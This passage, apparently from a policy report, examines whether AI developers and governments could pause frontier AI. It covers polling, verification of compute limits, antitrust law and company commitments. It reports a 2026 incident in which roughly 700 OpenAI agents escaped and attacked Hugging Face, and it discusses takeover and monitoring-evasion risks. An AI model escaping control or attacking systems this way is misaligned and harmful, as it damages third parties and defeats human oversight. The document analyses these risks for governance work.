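The same commenter also pointed out that if 99 companies think the next step is a bad idea and one thinks it's a good idea, that one can go ahead unless somebody has the power to stop it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It affects groups in which any member can act for everyone. Even if all the members are careful and want the same thing, whoever most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for the rest.

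Suppose the next step is fatal, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five developers, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To get the chance below 5% with five developers, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

With two developers the chance falls to 19%, which is one reason it matters that so few companies can build a frontier model. But if the five developers had to make the same decision every year, the chance that at least one went ahead within three years would rise to 79%.

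Real developers don't judge independently, because they read the same papers, use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance that anybody went ahead would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. Shared evidence could therefore help a lot, if it was good. But if a shared blind spot raised everybody's chance of error from 10% to 45%, the group would be slightly worse off than five independent developers with a 10% chance each, and there would be no dissenter to raise the alarm.

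The curse largely disappears if the group decides together. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. A fatal step would then require three of the five developers to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is under 1%. This is a strong argument for coordination, but a vote does not make the outvoted minority obey. Without a binding decision, preventing a fatal step requires every capable developer to believe in the danger and to judge it correctly nearly every time.

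### What the public believes

A large share of Americans already say they are worried, though how large depends on the question. YouGov and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how concerned they were. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on whether they thought extinction likely. Politico asked how great the risk was, and its results reached readers in Pakistan through Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026) and Chinese readers through the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026).

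| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
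| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Americans | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

People can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, so the 73% and the 27% may well describe the same public. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gets its 63% by counting everyone who told Politico that the risk was at least moderate. Concern can also fall. According to the Future of Life Institute, YouGov's figure fell from 46% in 2023 to 37% by March 2025, although AI improved enormously in between. That looks like the habituation that *People will try to make ASI* describes.

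Opinions about what to do are even more sensitive to wording. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, and that 63% of Republicans supported it. But when Politico set a pause against the argument that further development would bring benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue development.

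In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The public would probably accept a good deal of restraint, but it isn't demanding the decades-long ban that MIRI thinks is necessary.

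Politico also asked whether the United States should accept falling behind other countries if making AI safer required it. Of those polled, 43% said this was acceptable, and 37% would rather take the risk and keep the lead. So neither Bessent's view, that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead, nor the opposite view has majority support.

The bigger weakness is that few people vote on the issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause extinction but didn't put it in their top two. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks this could change suddenly, as it did with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans wasn't clear until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis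 to make people care about AI.

Politicians have already changed their minds quickly on a related question. In late 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centres, and most Democrats asked about it rejected the idea. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that by August 2026 candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses on data centres. But data centres already raise their neighbours' electricity bills, whereas the danger from superintelligence lies in the future. The headline suggests that the likely presidential candidates were still avoiding the question of pausing AI itself.

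All of these polls are American. They tell nobody what Chinese citizens think, let alone what Xi Jinping does.

### What researchers believe

AI researchers are harder to dismiss as ignorant of the subject. The 5–10% that Grace cited in 2022 comes from people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. The 5% is their median probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 10% comes from a different group of respondents, who estimated the chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way it could happen, so it should not have the higher probability, and this is a good reason not to treat either figure as a measurement.

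The next survey, in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This was long before AI agents began attacking other companies' computers. Belief in a serious danger has already spread a long way among experts in the field, though the belief that building superintelligence means near-certain death has not.

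### The Hugging Face incident

Many people who work on AI safety have hoped for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten governments but not bad enough to kill everyone. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a mild one. At first people thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but in late August an outside review by METR found that about 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

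The incident changed the minds of some influential people. Amodei says it was one of two things that persuaded him to call for a slower pace, along with AI's growing part in its own development. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Amodei admits that the incident is easy to dismiss as one company's failure. But he notes that milder versions have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

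OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. The company as a whole may not share his concern, though. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

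The incident did not move the US government towards a pause. Bessent ruled one out because of China, after METR had published its findings. This fits the prediction in *People will try to make ASI* that most signs of danger will be used as arguments for going faster, so that the good side gets there first. The argument makes some sense if the danger is that a hostile power will control a terrifying weapon. It makes much less sense if the danger is that no one will control it, and the July agents were not acting on anyone's orders. A warning shot can therefore alarm everyone without producing agreement about what the danger is.

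### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that others had said much the same as Coxon before, and asks why his warning spread when so many earlier ones had not. Part of the answer may be that other insiders confirmed it in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon within a day. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that no single company or country could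 solve the problem alone. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it is built without much better alignment.

People in the field had known for years that their colleagues talked like this. After that week, millions of outsiders knew it too, and the researchers knew that the outsiders knew. An employee at one company could also see the names of people at rival companies who shared the fear. This did more to create common knowledge than a new argument would have done.

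Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people treated the warning in Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Coxon answered this suspicion by telling Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says was only two months away. That makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. It doesn't clear Hubinger, who still works there, but saying publicly that your employer has no plan for controlling its main product would be an unlikely way to promote a share sale.

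Forlini complained that Coxon failed to say what anybody should do about the danger. This omission is serious because people who agree about the danger can still fail to act together if each is waiting for a different plan. The hunters in a stag hunt have to know that the others are willing and which stag they are all waiting for. By mid-September, frightened Americans could choose between Amodei's pacing, the Sanders bill and Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until there are rules.

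It is difficult to tell how much the resignation changed opinion. Data for Progress published its 68% figure the day after Coxon's post, so most of its interviews probably took place before it. Politico's lower figure for a pause came a week later, but the two questions were too different to show whether support had risen or fallen.

In 2022 Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important AI company leaders of the danger would lead to a decent slowdown. Four of those leaders now say AI is moving too fast, but they have not stopped. Either they are not yet frightened enough, or each is waiting for proof that the others have stopped.

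## Could anyone check that the others had stopped?

Each company and government may be waiting for proof that the others have stopped. The third premise of the impossibility claim is that nobody could supply that proof. This would be a serious obstacle, because the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check it, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out.

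Most verification proposals start with compute, because an outsider cannot tell how capable an AI system is by looking at the building that houses it. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a great deal of electricity.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a checker has to confirm two things: that the chips a country has declared are doing what the country says, and that it has no undeclared chips doing something else. The second check is necessary because even perfect records from declared data centres can't rule out undeclared ones.

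### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. The two MIRI researchers argue that hidden sites may be hard to find and that developers are learning to train one model across many sites, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow. Manufacturers would report each chip and its buyer. Inspectors would visit the buyers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in.

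A remote method would need less access. Each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where the chip was. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies from another machine, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

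A registry also has to be nearly complete. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Suppose the world has 10 million such chips and the registry covers 99% of them. A project that obtained all 100,000 unregistered chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

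The most likely gaps are smuggled chips, chips sold before the registry began, and chips that China makes for itself. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But China would still have to open its chip factories to inspectors.

### Looking for the buildings

Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100 chips. With cooling, they draw around 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Governments can use satellites to photograph the power lines and cooling equipment of a site that size without anyone's permission.

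Photographs don't show what the chips are doing, though. A site that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. A state could also hide its chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, or spread them across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

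Hiding a large computation slows it down. A single secret site with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, which gives spies and inspectors more time to find it. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute that don't depend on the other country's help.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre records every job, and a checker re-runs a sample of the jobs to verify the records. The operator must also show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 H100s supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain, which is about half a percent of the chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations.

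The difficulty is finding somewhere to re-run the jobs. An AI company's code and models are among its most valuable secrets, so the checker needs computers that both sides trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Devices attached to the chips could reduce the need for trust. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure the chips' power use. Software would compare the results with the operator's records. Security features inside the chips could be more precise, but owners might have to replace chips that lack them. Each side would also worry that the other had built spying tools into the devices, so experts from both would have to examine every design.

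These devices are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. They were more hopeful about one device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can take snapshots of its memory. The device's case destroys the chip if anybody tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in August 2026 IFP was still recommending hardware testbeds and a first fully verifiable data centre.

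The research would be cheap for a government. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that would help lead the research, to have at least $84 million a year for all its duties. Replacing insecure chips in the world's data centres would cost far more.

A simpler option, which reveals no code, is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and severely limit the data that flows in and out of each group. This would hinder training, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. Chips that answer questions could keep working, because they mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart think this needs physical access to the site but only minor changes to existing technology. However, a group of chips that can run a chatbot can also run an AI agent that does AI research, so these limits would do little to stop recursive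 self-improvement if most of the work consisted of agents thinking and writing code.

### Asking the people who would know

A secret project also needs staff, who might report it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying are three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues list. The other three are network taps, sensors and security features in chips. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how effective these would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

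Suppose each employee has a 1% chance per year of reporting a secret project. If 200 people know about it, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. If 20 people know, it is 18%. A government would choose loyal people and could threaten their families, so the real chance per employee might be much lower than 1%. Reports also become less likely if AI agents do most of the research, because fewer people would know about the project.

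Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones, for much the same reasons that alignment is difficult. A state planning to cheat would also have a strong incentive not to train its own models this way.

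### Letting outsiders into the companies

Some checking inside companies has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also announces that outside evaluators will work inside the company.

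The next test of this openness was only partly encouraging. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic has slowed down therefore has to trust METR. Even METR, which had unusual access, found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

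*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a more regular audit. A company would log every job on its chips, and people and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company that isn't pacing itself spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After pacing, it spends 19% on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers.

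A company could cheat by using computers outside the audit or by labelling capabilities research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, but it would still be doing far less capabilities research than before. A hidden foreign project would not appear in the audit.

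The information that each method gives away may decide whether governments and companies accept it.

| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss | What a rival might learn | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Chips leaving declared sites | Smuggled, older and home-made chips | How much compute a country has, and where | Yes, if governments consent |
| Remote location checks | Chips that move | Chips whose keys somebody has extracted | Rough locations | No, they need more secure chips |
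| Satellites and power use | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is running | Very little | Yes |
| Devices in or beside chips | Training that an operator has not declared | Cheating that exploits flaws in the devices | Code and models, if the design is poor | Not in a form that would stop a determined state |
| Limits on connections | Large training runs | Small runs and AI agents doing research | Very little | Nearly |
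| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Trade secrets, unless the rules are narrow | Yes |
| Auditors inside companies | False claims about research and compute | Projects outside the audit | Trade secrets, unless the auditors keep them | In an early form |

### Why a compute limit wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in three years. The table shows what this would mean for someone training the model in 90 days on H100s.

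| Years from now | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

By the third year, the project fits in a large room and is too small to identify by satellite. A single group of 128 chips with limited connections could train the model in about 15 weeks. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, the 360,000 chip-hours that the operator couldn't account for in one month would be more than enough to train it. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, and the project drops below that size in the second year.

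In December 2026 it emerged that leading AI models could be trained with less computation than many people had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

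In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. It seemed especially bad for Plan A, one of the longer-term agreements that Larsen and Dean suggest. Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips big enough to use them dangerously. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

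A third user pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, and guessed that the strongest had used about three times as much. The right limit for an agreement depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and nobody knows how much superintelligence would need. If it would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, sixfold gains each year would bring that down to 10^26 in about two and a half years. If it would already take only 10^26, a limit at that level would be too high from the first day.

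The sixfold rate comes from an industry that uses enormous amounts of compute for experiments, so an agreement that stopped most of them should slow the gains. If the gains fell to twofold a year, the same drop to 4.6 × 10^23 would take almost eight years instead of three. But a few researchers with today's AI agents might keep up a faster rate, and nobody has tried to stop an industry's algorithms from improving.

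### Four ways to respond

Governments could keep the limit effective by lowering it as fast as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to watch more and more places. They might begin with a few dozen giant data centres and end up visiting universities and ordinary businesses. The work would be easier if governments had already gathered most advanced chips into supervised sites, as MIRI wants.

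They could also restrict the research that produces better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from MIRI, argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, since progress in one can cancel out limits on another. The paper presents early work on how to check such restrictions and leaves open which research to prohibit. Checking would be difficult because people can develop algorithms without a factory. A ban could still make a large difference by ending open publication and big experiments, even if inspectors missed some researchers working on laptops. It would also intrude on science much more than counting chips would.

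Another possibility is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit remains useful when training takes less compute, but Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A limit on loss alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would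 rather combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next model. Those tests require access to the model, so inspectors can't use them on a project they haven't found.

The last response is to accept that the limit will become less effective and to use the time it gives. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of extremely fast self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The weakening of compute limits over time is a much smaller problem for a plan like this than for a thirty-year ban, because a dangerous project would probably still need thousands of chips in the first year or two,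 unless superintelligence turns out to need surprisingly little compute.

### What Anthropic said it would take

In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is close to a conditional commitment, though "expect" leaves Anthropic room to change its mind.

For a pause to work, several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic considers detecting violations a lower standard than verifying a pause, and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever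 continues in secret could take the lead. Past arms control systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long.

Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks Anthropic understated the barriers. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists five: too little time, the ease of hiding training runs, the need to cover every developer in the world, the need to control the chip supply chain, and China. He says Anthropic had acknowledged the first four.

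On chips, Goldstein quotes Anthropic as saying that the pace of progress becomes "determined entirely by the availability of compute". Anthropic is describing a future in which AI systems build their own successors. In the rest of the sentence, which Goldstein leaves out, Anthropic also mentions the discovery of more efficient algorithms. This makes the problem harder, because inspectors can't control those discoveries by controlling chips.

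Goldstein's most important point is about China, which Anthropic's post never mentions. He argues that Beijing is unlikely to cooperate and has shown interest in safeguards mainly to reduce the American lead. If he is right about Beijing's motives, better inspection technology won't be enough. But his prediction about what China's leaders want doesn't show that inspectors would be unable to check an agreement those leaders did want.

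### How certain detection has to be

Checking can help an agreement by deterring states from cheating. In the two-state game, to deter a state that believed the danger was 10%, checking had to have at least a 39% chance of detecting cheating and leading to an effective response. For a state that believed the danger was 5%, the chance had to be about 97%.

Several mediocre methods together can reach the lower figure. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had only a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in time, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. To reach 97%, each would need a 44% chance. Real methods are not fully independent. For instance, if inspectors, sensors and network taps cover only declared sites, one well-hidden site would escape all three. The rival must also be able to respond once it knows, and a discovery the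 week before the project finishes may be too late.

Checking can also reassure a state that would hold back if it trusted its rival. At a 15% danger, a state in the game should hold back only if it is at least 79% confident that the other will. Suppose it starts at 60% and runs a check that catches a cheat 80% of the time and wrongly flags an honest state 5% of the time. If the check finds nothing, the state's confidence rises to 88%, which is enough. So an agreement between frightened states can work even if inspections would miss one secret project in five.

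If a leader would cheat whatever the odds of being caught, inspectors have to find the project. An 88% chance of finding it leaves a 12% chance that it goes ahead unnoticed, which could mean a 12% chance of extinction if MIRI is right. People who reject imperfect verification for this reason still have to compare it with an open race, in which nobody is trying to stop any of the projects.

More sensitive checks also produce more false alarms. If an honest state is checked every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would therefore be unlikely to last two years, even if nobody cheated. The parties would need to agree in advance on what follows an alarm, such as the right to visit the suspicious site within days, and on how much evidence would justify resuming development.

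## Can rival companies hold each other back?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have all said that AI is moving too fast. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. The best evidence on whether these rivals can restrain one another is what they have promised since 2024 and what they did afterwards.

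### What a company loses by slowing down

A developer that holds back its next model gives customers and researchers a reason to leave for a rival. It also has to keep its investors, because frontier developers spend enormous sums on data centres long before the revenue arrives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

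Investors may tolerate slowdowns more than this suggests. On 30 November, when Anthropic was already listed, Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a short postponement costs far less than a real pause. Still, if investors were certain to punish any slowdown, they would have sold. OpenAI also survived a pause. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to stop training its models for a time.

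Newcomers are a slower threat because they have to catch up first. If the nearest followers are six months behind and the leaders halve their pace, the followers gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. They would catch up in six months if the leaders stopped completely, and in two years if the leaders slowed by a quarter. It would probably take longer than that, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy if the leaders released less.

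The leading companies already work together to prevent some of this copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft. All three gain from protecting their lead, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether they would give up any of that lead.

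### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning illegal whatever the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause could be illegal per se. Competitors who agree to limit their output normally break the law, and a pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

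Pleading safety might not help in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

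The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each has a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market. A formal pact between the companies carries the most legal risk. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also the evidence a prosecutor would use to prove that an agreement existed.

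In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if others verifiably did the same. That statement is legally much safer than a contract, but if rivals replied to it and then all stopped on the same day, a court could still infer an agreement.

Some people think the companies exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They are probably right about shared tests and warnings, but a binding agreement to stop training is much more open to an antitrust challenge.

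### What a government could authorise

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the government. One possibility is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter would be faster than legislation, but it would not prevent lawsuits by customers or states. One expert wanted binding rules for AI instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives were wrong.

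In April the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. A cautious lawyer would want a firmer assurance that a collaboration was legal.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would give companies more protection. It would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. The risks covered include AI escaping human control and AI improving itself in a way that makes such an escape likely.

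The protection has limits. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. That could be hard for companies that also saved billions of dollars by training fewer models. The attorney general could also ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. One of those risks is that China or another adversary develops AI that seriously threatens American security. An administration that thought a pause would help China could therefore use the bill to try to stop it.

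Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. Companies that obey a legal command aren't conspiring, and the law would also bind newcomers. He considers this the least likely solution in the near term. Competition law is an obstacle to a private pact, but Congress could remove it without China's consent or new technology.

### What the companies have promised

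| Attempt | What the signatories promised | Condition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To publish safety frameworks, and not to build or release a model whose risks they could not keep tolerable | None concerning rivals | Mostly the companies themselves |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing; employees asked the US government for help | None | Nobody |
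| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Anthropic would admit outside evaluators | None for this step; limits on speed need other companies and governments | The evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None | Auditors and board committees at each company |
| Anthropic's further steps, November 2026 | A 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, and a delay to the next training run | None | Evaluators working inside the company |

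The Seoul commitments were the strictest on paper. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed them at an international summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each was to publish a framework by February 2025 defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

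The companies kept these promises unevenly. By the end of 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. xAI issued a draft on time but finished its framework about three months after its own deadline. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a sensible precaution for one company, but across the group it means that one reckless company could lead the others to relax their safeguards.

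*Pacing the Frontier* was a request from employees, not a pledge by their companies. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the day after publication. Their seniority was more unusual than their number. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the newer company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

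Amodei's September plan went further because Anthropic committed, on its own, to the first step. This step gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and laptops, so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this would need government support for legal reasons. The third step is to try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

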